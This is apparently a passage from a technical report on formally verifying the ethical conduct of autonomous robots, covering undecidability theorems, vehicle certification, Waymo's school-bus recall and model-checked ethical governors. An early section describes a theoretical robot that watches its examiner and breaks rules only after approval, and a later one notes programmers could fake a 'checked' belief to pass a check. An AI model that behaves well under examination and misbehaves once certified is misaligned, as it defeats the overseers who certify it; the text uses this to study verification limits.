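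*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, a later paper by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), uses robots that do nothing. Its two cases happen to match the two halves of Asimov's First Law. The construction for the ban on injuring people starts with an idle robot that begins to injure people if *M* stops. The construction for the duty to prevent harm starts with an obedient robot that goes idle if *M* stops, since idling can violate that duty. The proof requires that good behaviour at the start cannot make up for what follows, which is true of most safety rules. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also note a stronger result, that no procedure can eventually approve every conforming robot without also approving some robot that breaks the rules.

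### Robots that respond to the checker

These constructions need memory that can grow without limit, either built in or on a connected outside computer, because *M* may need more and more of it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice. Their second theorem from 2021 uses neither this assumption nor the halting problem.

Suppose a module inspects two robots and decides whether the message that one is about to send the other complies with a rule. Suppose also that the sender can consult this module about its own next message. The sender is programmed to send an illegal message if the module predicts a legal one, and a legal message if the module predicts an illegal one. The module is wrong in both cases, even if it is not an algorithm.

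The theorem assumes that the module always answers yes or no, never "I don't know". It also assumes that the robot can run or call the module and, in the situation concerned, can choose between a permitted message and a forbidden one. When memory is limited, the theorem therefore rules out only modules that work on the scale of a robot, not a much larger laboratory checker that no robot can consult.

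The 2022 paper extends the idea to examiners who have the program and can also test the robot for a limited time. The robot can follow the examiner's progress, and it breaks the rules only after the examiner approves it. If the examiner rejects it, it behaves well for ever, so either verdict is wrong.

For a certifying body, approving a bad robot is a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one. If examiners see in the program that a robot will misbehave once it has a certificate, they can refuse the certificate. The refusal is technically an error, because the rejected robot goes on to obey every rule, but it leaves no resident worse off. The theorem rules out an examiner who is right about every robot, but an examiner who never approves a bad robot and sometimes rejects a good one can still exist.

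### What the theorems leave possible

These results don't rule out a proof about one particular robot. Jilk says so and gives the example of an agent that never acts, which breaks no rule against acting badly. He expects such proofs to be laborious for anything more capable, since developers have to redo them whenever they change the code. If the robot learns, the proof must also cover everything it might learn.

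Jilk thinks it would be much easier to build a governor, a separate component that compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks it if it breaks them, but Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors". The two positions are about different tasks. A governor at the last step before the motors has to check whether the rules permit one proposed action, given a finite history. A program can do this if the rules are decidable and some permitted action is always available. The governor does not have to predict what an arbitrary program will ever do. The theorems do exclude a governor that predicts the future conduct of every robot it might encounter.

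They do not make a narrow claim any easier to check than a broad one. "The robot never raises its arm above one metre" is a single rule, but it is non-trivial because some robots obey it and others don't. The background program *M* defeats a general checker for this rule just as it does for all 40. The same argument applies to the claim that the robot never chooses an action it believes will harm a person, if the agent's programming language lets it run *M* and choose such an action when *M* stops.

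Restricting the program and its inputs helps. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so if *M* runs inside it without stopping, the program must eventually repeat a state, and a checker can detect this. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable if finite-state automata can describe both the robot's behaviour and the property. Suppose the tea robot's agent has 20 bits of memory and receives ten on-off alerts. A computer can go through all 2³⁰ combinations of memory and input, about a billion. With a gigabyte of memory, the agent would still have finitely many states, but the number of states would have more than two billion digits.

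Examiners could also use this method to check catalogue rules that, like the narrow claim, are only about what the small agent decides. But most of the 40 rules also involve cameras, wheels and people, which nobody can reduce to 30 bits.

### Approving cars against traffic law

Governments are letting automated cars onto public roads, so they already have to decide how much evidence of rule-following to demand. Their regulations differ in how strict a claim of compliance they require.

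UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Before approving a car, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. California's 2018 deployment rules required manufacturers to certify that their cars were designed to comply with the state's vehicle code, except where breaking it would make people safer. This wrote the broad exception for emergencies into law, but deciding when it applies is still difficult.

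The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a weaker demand that is easier to support with evidence. A car must be able to travel "safely and legally", and the Act defines travelling legally as having an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Trials can bound that risk, although no finite number of them can establish that a car will never break a rule. The Act leaves open what level of risk is acceptable and whether a regulator should measure it per mile, per journey or per occasion on which the rule applies.

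The US federal government does not approve a car's driving before the car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA took up Waymo's trouble with school buses through such an investigation.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. On 17 October, NHTSA began investigating how the software was designed to follow school-bus laws and how well it followed them.

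Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature in its cars was meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Two reasonable rules, to wait for a school bus and not to obstruct it, had come into conflict.

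The feature was not new, but the conflict appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo began to deploy the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Most of the 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July were therefore evidence about a program that did not behave this way.

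Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company tested a fix and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour but no collisions.

The violations continued. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, Austin's school district had recorded 23 and Atlanta's nine. The Austin district had cameras on its buses and passed the cases to the police, so its evidence did not depend on Waymo's monitoring.

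At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) took this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board. Even a perfect proof about the car's software could not have prevented the violation, because the false information came from a person. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so a regulator that compares automated cars with ordinary traffic would not be setting a high standard here.

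On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the fix. The inquiry was still open in early December 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

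The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in broad use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. To find out, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period, and which incidents came from the original conflict rather than from other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake. In June 2026 Waymo also notified the regulator of a recall of 3,871 driving systems for a different problem, described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

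A test at the level of 1 in 1,000 may well have missed the school-bus problem. Waymo's chief safety officer, in a statement quoted by Blad, put the number of school-bus encounters at "thousands" a week. Even if that means only 2,000, the cars had about 40,000 encounters in the 20 or so school weeks up to late January. The 32 violations that Austin and Atlanta recorded would then be fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. But other cities may have had violations that nobody recorded, and many of the encounters may have been with moving buses. If only one encounter in ten involved a bus with its stop arm out, the 32 violations would mean a failure rate of 8 in 1,000.

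## Choosing and stating a narrow property of the robot's reasoning

A certifying body that cannot check the tea robot against all 40 rules can still look for one statement about the agent that is provable and worth having. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose that verifiers prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation. In logic:

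B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

Here φ is anything the agent might set out to achieve, and *bad* is whatever the designers have listed as bad. The formula means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For the tea robot, φ might be reaching room 4 by the east corridor, and *bad* might be a collision with a resident.

Designers have to fill in this template before a model checker can use it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define the language in which the group states properties for its checker. In that language, B applies only to a single fact, such as "the corridor is clear", whereas φ → ◇bad is a prediction. The designers of the tea robot would therefore give the agent a ready-made belief about each route and check a formula such as

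□(B harmful(east_corridor) → ¬I use(east_corridor))

They need one formula like this for each option. The prediction is no longer part of the formula, so another part of the program has to work out that the east corridor is dangerous today and add the belief.

### Why judge a robot by its beliefs?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons, and the practical one is that nobody has an exact model of the world, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. A proof about outcomes has to assume a model, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the assumptions may lie so deep in it that even the modellers overlook them. Suppose a proof that the tea robot never hits anyone uses a simulated corridor in which residents walk at no more than one metre per second. The proof doesn't cover a resident who walks faster, and a reader of the certificate would have no way of knowing that. A property about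 beliefs avoids this problem because the checker can feed the agent every combination of inputs, whatever the world is like.

The other reason is that people judge each other in a similar way. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that we consider a person's behaviour safe if she took all the information she had into account and competently made the safest decision she could. They call a robot "innocent" if it causes an accident because its beliefs were inaccurate. They think the public may take an accident more seriously if the robot knew about the danger and went ahead, and that few safeguards would protect anyone from a "vindictive" robot.

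The comparison with people is fair, but the formula captures only part of it. We also blame people for what they failed to find out. A nurse who gives the wrong medicine because she didn't read the label cannot defend herself by saying she believed it was the right one. The formula restricts what the agent does with its beliefs but doesn't require it to form any.

For an unmanned aircraft, a proof about the agent can replace the usual assumption that the pilot means well. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues write that certifiers assume a human pilot does not intend to use the aircraft for murder and will disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives.

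### Properties about trying

Other useful properties describe what the agent must believe before it stops, or what it must try to do. In one of the group's examples, robots search for survivors after an earthquake. The area is a small grid, and a robot can detect a person only in the square it occupies. The group verified this property:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The sign ∨ means "or". Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it either believes it has found someone or believes that the area is empty. Each time the robot looks, the checker explores both the case where the robot sees a person and the case where it does not. The robot can still leave a survivor under the rubble if its sensors miss them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not count this as an error by the agent, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

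Another robot lifts the rubble. The group could not prove that this robot will eventually believe the survivor is free, because the rubble might never clear. They instead proved that once the robot believes it knows where the survivor is, it will eventually either intend to free her or believe she is free. The satellite property from the same research has a similar form: whenever the agent believes it is off its path, it will intend to return. For a satellite whose thrusters may fail beyond repair, the group verified the weaker property that eventually either the agent always believes it is on its path, or it has told ground control about the problem.

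The word "eventually" in these properties sets no deadline. If the tea robot must eventually intend to call for help when it believes a resident has fallen, it can satisfy the property by forming that intention the next morning. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser he would like to verify, for example, that when someone asks the robot a question, the probability that it believes it has been asked and then intends to reply within 30 seconds is at least 80%. At the time, his group could verify either beliefs and intentions or probabilities, but not both.

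Probabilities matter for the original property too. The agent either believes that a route is harmful or does not, while the camera may give a 30% chance that someone is there. The program needs a threshold to turn that 30% into a belief or discard it. If designers set the threshold at 50%, the agent can knowingly, in the everyday sense, take a 30% risk and still satisfy the formula.

### When every option is bad

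If an agent believes that all its options lead to something bad, the formula forbids it from choosing any of them. The tea robot can usually avoid this by stopping and waiting, but an aircraft that is low on fuel has to land somewhere.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, therefore gave an agent a ranked policy and proved that it chooses, to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical plan available. Dennis and Fisher later summarised the emergency-landing case from this work. The policy contains four principles, with the gravest to violate first:

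1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

The aircraft has up to four landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines, and a field with people in it. Landing in the empty field violates none of the four principles. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines violates only the principle about property, and landing in the field with people violates the principle about people. If the empty field is unavailable, the principles therefore leave a tie between the road and the field with power lines.

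*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the same agent, used a more detailed policy that breaks the tie. That policy did not include the empty field, but adding it as the first choice gives the following order, where a higher rank means a graver violation.

| Sites still available | Agent's choice | What the choice violates, with ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Empty field | Nothing |
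| Road, power-line field, field with people | Road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Power-line field, field with people | Power-line field | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

To compare two plans, the agent first looks at the most serious concern each violates. The field with people loses to both other sites because it violates a concern of rank 5, while the most serious concern they violate is of rank 4. If the most serious concerns have the same rank, the agent goes down the ranks until one plan violates fewer concerns than the other. The road and the power-line field both violate a concern of rank 4, but only the power-line field violates one of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

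The policy records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how severe or likely the violation would be. Denting a crash barrier and cutting off a hospital's electricity could both count as damage to infrastructure. A one-in-a-million risk to a person outranks the certain destruction of a power line. Because harm to animals ranks above damage to the aircraft, the agent would choose to wreck the aircraft rather than risk hitting a sheep. Some certifying bodies may find these consequences acceptable, but they should know about them before accepting the policy.

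The agent uses the ranking only when its ordinary plans run out or fail. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. Using a separate planner keeps the agent small, which matters because verifying very large agents is probably infeasible, as Fisher told Muehlhauser.

The same paper includes a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The agent first turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent then turns left, which breaks a rule of rank 2, but the other aircraft matches the turn. Two plans remain, and both risk a collision with an aircraft, which has rank 4. The agent chooses to return to base because the alternative, an emergency landing, violates two further concerns.

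For this case, the group verified that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as grave. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe the result a little more strongly, saying that the agent violates a principle only because all the other options were *worse*. The verified formulas also allow the other options to be equally bad. This difference matters in a certificate, because an agent that chose at random between equally grave plans would satisfy the formulas but not that description.

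Other researchers have continued this line of work. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) use model checking to determine which actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites the ranked-plan result and proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, using priorities that the system's developers can configure.

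### Checking the reasoning and checking the rules

A proof that the agent always picks the least bad option according to its policy doesn't show that the policy is any good. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher therefore divide the properties they have verified into two kinds. Some establish that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and others use scenarios to establish that the designers gave it the right rules. They compare this to the distinction between verification and validation.

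Their example of checking the reasoning is a governor that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's laws. The model checker ran the governor on two or three tasks with every combination of labels marking which task was better under each law. Whenever the governor selected a task that violated the Third Law, every other task violated the First or the Second. The tasks had no content beyond their labels, so the result holds for any tasks with those labels. For the same reason, the result cannot show whether Asimov's laws are the right ones.

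To check the rules, verifiers describe a situation, decide what the right choice is, and see whether the agent makes it. For the emergency landing, they varied which sites were available and checked that the aircraft landed on the road only if there was no empty field. These scenario checks are needed because a check of the reasoning alone would have passed the smart home that would not evacuate at night. The home failed the scenario property that it always chooses to evacuate if there is a fire.

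Scenario properties can also expose gaps in a policy. Suppose the verifiers require that the aircraft land among power lines only if there is no road. The four principles alone don't make the agent prefer the road, so the check could fail, and the designers would learn that they need finer ranks. But like the staged tests in the corridor, scenario properties cover only situations that somebody thought of. A model checker can check every variation of a fire by day or by night, but it won't check a flood unless somebody specifies one.

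*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of talk slides by Dennis (2023), lists a third kind, "sanity checking" properties, which cover overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. The claim that the tea robot never chooses an action it believes will harm a person is probably of this kind. The certifying body would want the claim to hold whether the designers ranked privacy above punctuality or below it.

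### What makes a property worth proving

A property is worth proving only if some plausible mistake in the program would break it. The satellite's programmers found several mistakes by attempting proofs. They tried to prove that the agent would always eventually get onto its path, but the proof failed because the agent could try to go to two places at once. This could happen if the satellite received a message to move elsewhere while it was already correcting its position.

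The formula about the east corridor could fail for an equally ordinary reason. A BDI agent checks a plan's conditions when it selects the plan. If a resident steps into the corridor after the robot has set off, the agent may come to believe that the route is harmful while still intending to use it. The checker would return this run as a counterexample unless the programmers had made the agent drop the intention at once.

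The property must also concern a harm that matters to the people who will live with the robot and that can result from a choice. No property of the agent will prevent a skid on a wet floor. Scalds are different, because the agent decides whether to hand over the cup:

□(B hot(cup) ∧ B unsteady(resident) → ¬I hand_over(cup))

A nurse can say whether this is the right rule if somebody translates it into plain English. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests such translations so that people without training in logic can compare the verified properties with what they need. The translation must keep the word "believes", or the nurse will think that the robot never hands a hot cup to anyone unsteady.

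Finally, the agent must not be able to satisfy the property trivially. If a tea robot's programmers forget to include any beliefs about danger, B harmful(east_corridor) is always false. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula holds in every run, for this route and every other. The model checker therefore reports success, even though the robot will drive into anyone in the corridor.

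The same thing can happen to a well-written agent if the verifiers leave danger out of the inputs they give it. Dennis and colleagues note that without a model of what the search robot might perceive, they could have checked its behaviour only when it did not believe it could see anyone. The problem can also arise in operation. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a robot for a nuclear waste store that may use one of its plans only if it holds neither of two beliefs about radiation. The robot meets that condition in a clean room, but also in a contaminated room if its radiation sensor has failed and reports nothing.

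The repair is to add a companion property, a *duty to look*. For the tea robot, it could be:

□(I use(east_corridor) → B checked(east_corridor))

An agent without beliefs violates this property as soon as it intends to use the corridor. The programmers could still cheat by giving the agent the belief checked(east_corridor) from the start, so the verifiers should prove that the agent acquires this belief only after running a scan. They should also prove that if a scan detects a person, the agent comes to believe the route is harmful. The belief checked(east_corridor) should expire, since an hour-old scan is poor evidence of who is in the corridor now.

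The search robot has a property that can serve as a duty to look, although Dennis and colleagues don't call it that. If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for every square in the grid, it will eventually believe it is in that square. They checked this for every square of a three-by-three grid. Without this property, a robot that believed from the start that the area was empty could leave at once and still satisfy the property about leaving.

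Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that a robot may need to ask a person what they want before it can decide whether to intervene. They suggest that a home-support robot might confirm that a smoker knows the risks and then let him smoke in peace.

An agent that never intends anything satisfies both the harm formula and the tea robot's duty to look, so a robot that does nothing all day would pass. To exclude it, the verifiers can borrow the idea of the satellite that reports to ground control. They can require that whenever someone orders tea, the agent eventually either believes it has delivered the tea or tells the staff that it can't.

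## Proving the property: a worked case

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), researchers in Liverpool and Bristol, proved properties of this kind for a robot's governor, a program that ranks the robot's options by Asimov's laws. They tested it on a small humanoid robot and then model-checked it. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, they say they verified that the system "obeys Asimov's three laws of robotics". That is a claim about a whole catalogue of laws, but they proved something much narrower.

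### The robots and the governor

The team used two NAO humanoid robots, one carrying the governor and the other standing in for a person. They walked in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with objects A and B on the far side. The team declared A dangerous and B safe, and counted a robot as in danger if it came within a metre of A. Four cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, so the governed robot did not need to find the "person" with its own sensors. The governed robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the "person", which gave it time to intercept.

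The robot's ordinary controller suggested two tasks, walking to A or walking to B. About once a second, a separate ethical layer evaluated them as follows:

1. A simulator predicts where each task would leave the robot and the person. In the simulation, the person walks straight towards an object without knowing whether it is dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre.
2. If every task would let the person get too close to danger, a planner adds three more. Each takes the robot to a point on the person's predicted path.
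3. The governor, which the paper calls the Ethical Decision Module, compares the tasks and selects one.
4. A recorder logs the scores, the governor's beliefs and the comparisons, so that people can reconstruct the decision later.

The governor first compares how far each task keeps the person from danger. If the tasks are equal on this, it compares how close they bring the robot to the place it was told to go, and then how far they keep the robot from danger. Two rules break any remaining tie. If the person is far from danger, the governor picks the task that gets the robot to the interception point with the most time to spare. If the person is close to danger, it picks the task with the shortest walk, because the robot might fall over on the way.

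Each of the three main comparisons has a threshold beyond which the governor treats all distances as equally good. In most of the demonstrations, the threshold for the person was 1.5 metres. A task that leaves her 1.6 metres from A therefore ties with one that leaves her 2.4 metres away, and the governor next compares the two on the robot's orders. A task that leaves her 1.2 metres away loses to both.

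The simulator infers the person's destination from the direction she is walking. If she stands still, it infers no destination, and the governor believes she is safe. This was good enough for the arena, but in a care home a resident who isn't moving may have fallen.

### Five demonstrations

| What the team tested | The "person" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Law | Stood still | A, not ordered | Went to B instead |
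| Second Law before Third | Stood still | A, on the person's order | Went to A |
| First Law before Third | Walked towards A | B, not ordered | Intercepted the "person", then went to B |
| First Law before Second and Third | Walked towards A | A, on the person's order | Intercepted the "person", then went to A |
| The extra rules | Walked towards A | B, not ordered | Intercepted the "person" closer to A, then went to B |

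In the third demonstration, the governor compared five tasks: going to A, to B or to one of three interception points. Going to A, to B or to the last interception point would have let the "person" get too close to A. The other two interception points were risky for the robot, and the governor chose the one further from A. The simulator had misjudged the walking times, so the robot approached from the side instead of waiting in the path. It still stopped the "person" because the ethical layer kept revising the plan.

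In the fifth, the robot reached the path in time and intercepted the "person" head-on, but much closer to A. The team had also lowered the danger thresholds to 1 metre for this demonstration, so the extra rules may not explain the whole difference.

Bremner and colleagues show a single trial of each demonstration. They describe each as representative of several trials with the same settings, but do not say how many they ran or whether any failed. By the formula for clean trials, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, at 95% confidence. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work and that its logs are readable, but not how reliable the mechanism is.

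### An earlier proof that included the world

Some of the same researchers had already tried to verify an ethical robot together with its surroundings. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* started from Winfield's experiment with the virtual hole, in which the robot saved at least one of two "people" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The team rebuilt the experiment in Java because their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), checks Java programs.

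A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the model represented the arena as a five-by-five grid of squares. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and the two people started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. The team did prove that if the robot believes that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe she has fallen in.

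They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. On the grid, the first person never fell in, and the second fell in with probability 0.71875, so the robot always saved at least one person and both survived in about 28% of runs. The real robot's results were far worse than those in the model.

The calculation was correct for the grid, but the grid differed from the arena in several ways. The real robot could not cross the arena in one step. The real "people" moved steadily towards the hole, and the runs differed mainly in small variations of starting time and direction. The figure for the second person also depended on how the program chose the robot's first move. It always sent the robot to the same far corner, because no safely reachable square was closer to the goal. This put the hole between the robot and her. The paper notes that the outcome would have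 differed if the program had chosen at random among safely reachable squares at the same distance from the hole.

The same paper checked the governor on its own, without a grid. The checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations per action, so 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the governor selected an action predicted to put the person in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do so too. This result doesn't depend on assumptions about walking speeds, though it can't be used to work out how often anybody falls in.

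### What the model checker varied

The 2019 proof also leaves out the world. The governor doesn't use the distances directly when it ranks two tasks, only the results of comparing them. The team therefore replaced the simulator with an environment model that supplies every possible set of results. For two tasks, the checker varied:

- whether the governor believes the person is close to danger (2 possibilities)
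- which task is better for the person, or neither (3)
- which task better follows the order, or neither (3)
- which task is safer for the robot, or neither (3)
- which task has the shorter walk (2)
- which task has the longer wait (2)

The paper does not give the total, but if each run receives a complete set of results, there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. The environment model is unconstrained because it includes all of them.

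Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each of Asimov's laws:

1. **First Law.** If the governor chooses a task, the other task is not better for the person.
2. **Second Law.** If the chosen task leaves the robot further from the place it was told to go, the other task would put the person in more danger.
3. **Third Law.** If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the other task would either put the person in more danger or leave the robot further from the place it was told to go.

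All three held. On a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, the checks took 43, 48 and 52 seconds, and each explored 1,192 states of the governor's program.

The paper's printed formula for the Third Law does not match its explanation in words. The formula refers to the person's danger where it should refer to the robot's. As printed, it applies only if the governor has chosen one task when the other task is better for the person. A working governor never does this, so the formula would hold trivially. This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the file the team checked, but a certifying body would still have to read that file, which the team has archived publicly.

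The properties can also be derived on paper. The governor chooses a task only if it beats every other task in the ranking. If the chosen task is worse at following the order, it must have won because it is better for the person, which is the second property. The other two follow in the same way. The model checker checks the program itself. For instance, it would detect two "if" statements in the wrong order that made the governor compare orders before danger to the person.

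However, it would not detect a mistake inside a comparison. The code that decides which of two distances is better belongs to the environment model, so the checker never examined it. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than" there, the robot would prefer tasks that take the person closer to danger, and all three proofs would still succeed. The paper's printed definition of these comparisons has its inequalities reversed in just this way. The robot moved in the right direction in the demonstrations, so its code was presumably correct, but the proofs do not show this.

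### Adding a third task

Three tasks form three pairs, and the checker has to vary the comparisons for each pair. This raises the number of combinations to 2 × (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2)³ = 2,519,424, 11,664 times as many as for two tasks. The team stopped this check after a week because the model had become too large.

Bremner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the tool, AJPF. It checks a program by running it along every possible path, which takes more time and memory than checking a simplified model. The main advantage is usually that the result applies to the program the robot will run. But this governor was written in Python, so AJPF ran a Java model that the team's software had generated from it, and the team lost that advantage.

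They also tried to prove that the governor always ends up choosing one of the three tasks. The attempt quickly failed because the environment model could rank task 1 as better for the person than task 2, task 2 as better than task 3, and task 3 as better than task 1. No task then beats both of the others, so the governor chooses none. Real distances cannot form such a circle, because if task 1 keeps the person further from A than task 2 does, and task 2 keeps her further away than task 3, then task 1 must also keep her further away than task 3.

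The team therefore built a constrained environment model with two assumptions. The first is that every individual comparison is *transitive*, which rules out circles like this one. This leaves 19 of the 27 possible sets of results for each of the three main comparisons, and 6 of 8 for walking and for waiting. The total falls to 2 × 19³ × 6² = 493,848, about a fifth of the unconstrained number.

The second assumption is that the overall ranking is transitive and *antisymmetric*, which means that two tasks can never each be preferable to the other. The first assumption does not guarantee this. Suppose task 1 is better for the person than task 2, while task 3 ties with both. If task 2 follows the order better than task 3, and task 3 follows it better than task 1, the governor's ranking is again circular.

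With these assumptions, the three properties held for three tasks as well.

| Tasks | Environment model | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Unconstrained | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | Unconstrained | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Constrained | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The proof that the governor always chooses a task then also succeeded, in about three days.

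The assumptions are reasonable for this robot. The simulator gives each task one number for each distance, and comparing numbers can't produce a cycle. The thresholds don't cause one either, because two tasks tie only if both are on the good side of the threshold. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs along these lines, and mention that a runtime monitor could check such assumptions while the robot operates. They also assume that no two tasks get exactly the same score. If two otherwise equal tasks had walks of exactly the same length, neither would rank above the other, and the governor might choose nothing.

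The proof also covers only two or three tasks, but the governor compared five whenever it rescued the "person". Bremner and colleagues argue that three are enough because the planner adds three tasks, but the governor compares these with the two it already has. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives about 4 × 10²⁰ unconstrained combinations. The argument on paper extends to five, since the chosen task must still rank above each of the others. That establishes that the ranking is sound, but it doesn't show that the program applies it correctly to five tasks.

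### Proofs since 2019

More recent work has brought the proof closer to the running program, but there is little sign yet of proofs that handle many more options. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still recommends AJPF for agents written in the GWENDOLEN language. AJPF can check these programs directly, without translating them first.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used the same combination on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Their agent has a single plan, to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. This is a much smaller problem than ranking three tasks. They verified that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express deadlines.

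The paper prints part of the environment model for this check. That part can make the agent believe it has stopped, but never that it is too close. Unless the rest of the code can do so, the property holds trivially, because the agent never believes it is too close. In laboratory tests, the team did trigger the plan by moving obstacles, and the robot stopped every time.

Other researchers use different tools. Ghosh and Smith ran experiments to test whether their method is computationally feasible. According to *Formal Raising*, their 2026 follow-up adds changing surroundings, several agents and a case study with an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* ranks actions much as the 2019 governor does. When two actions violate the same number of principles at every level of priority, its program reports that the rules do not decide between them, so that someone can step in or add a rule. The paper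 names scalability as an open problem.

### What a certificate could say

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a person, but the 2019 governor measures harm only by the person's distance from a dangerous object. If the robot knocked the person over in the safe half of the arena, the governor's ranking would not count this as harm. A separate collision-avoidance routine is supposed to prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover that routine. The governor also measures obedience only by how close the robot gets to a named object, so the proof doesn't apply to orders such as "wait here" or "fetch help".

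The First Law property is also only a comparison between tasks. If both tasks leave the person next to the dangerous object, the governor satisfies the property by picking the less dangerous task, even though she comes to harm. That may be the best the robot can do, but "obeys the First Law" suggests she is safe.

The proof applies to the version of the governor that has received an order from a person and uses the two extra rules. The first four demonstrations ran without the extra rules, and the fifth apparently ran without an order, so it seems none of them used the exact version the team verified.

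When Dennis and Fisher later used this governor as their example of checking the reasoning, they claimed only that the program follows the chosen preferences. A truthful certificate would have to be narrower still:

When this governor has received an order and has two or three tasks to choose from, a model of its program never selects a task if the comparisons supplied to it rank another task higher. The comparisons rank tasks first by the person's distance from danger, then by the order, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. For three tasks, the result assumes that the comparisons are consistent with one another.

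The certificate should also state the thresholds. The checker's input included only which task was better, not any distance in metres, so the same proof would hold for a governor that classifies a person as safe one centimetre from the danger.

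## From a proven choice to what the robot does

The safety agent that Benjumea and colleagues put on their nuclear inspection robot has one plan, which runs when the agent believes an obstacle is too close. The agent orders the robot to stop and then adds "stopped" to its beliefs, without waiting for a reading from the wheels. If the cable to the motors came loose, the robot would hit the obstacle while its agent believed it had stopped, and the proof that the agent eventually believes it has stopped would still be correct.

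### Where harm can still enter

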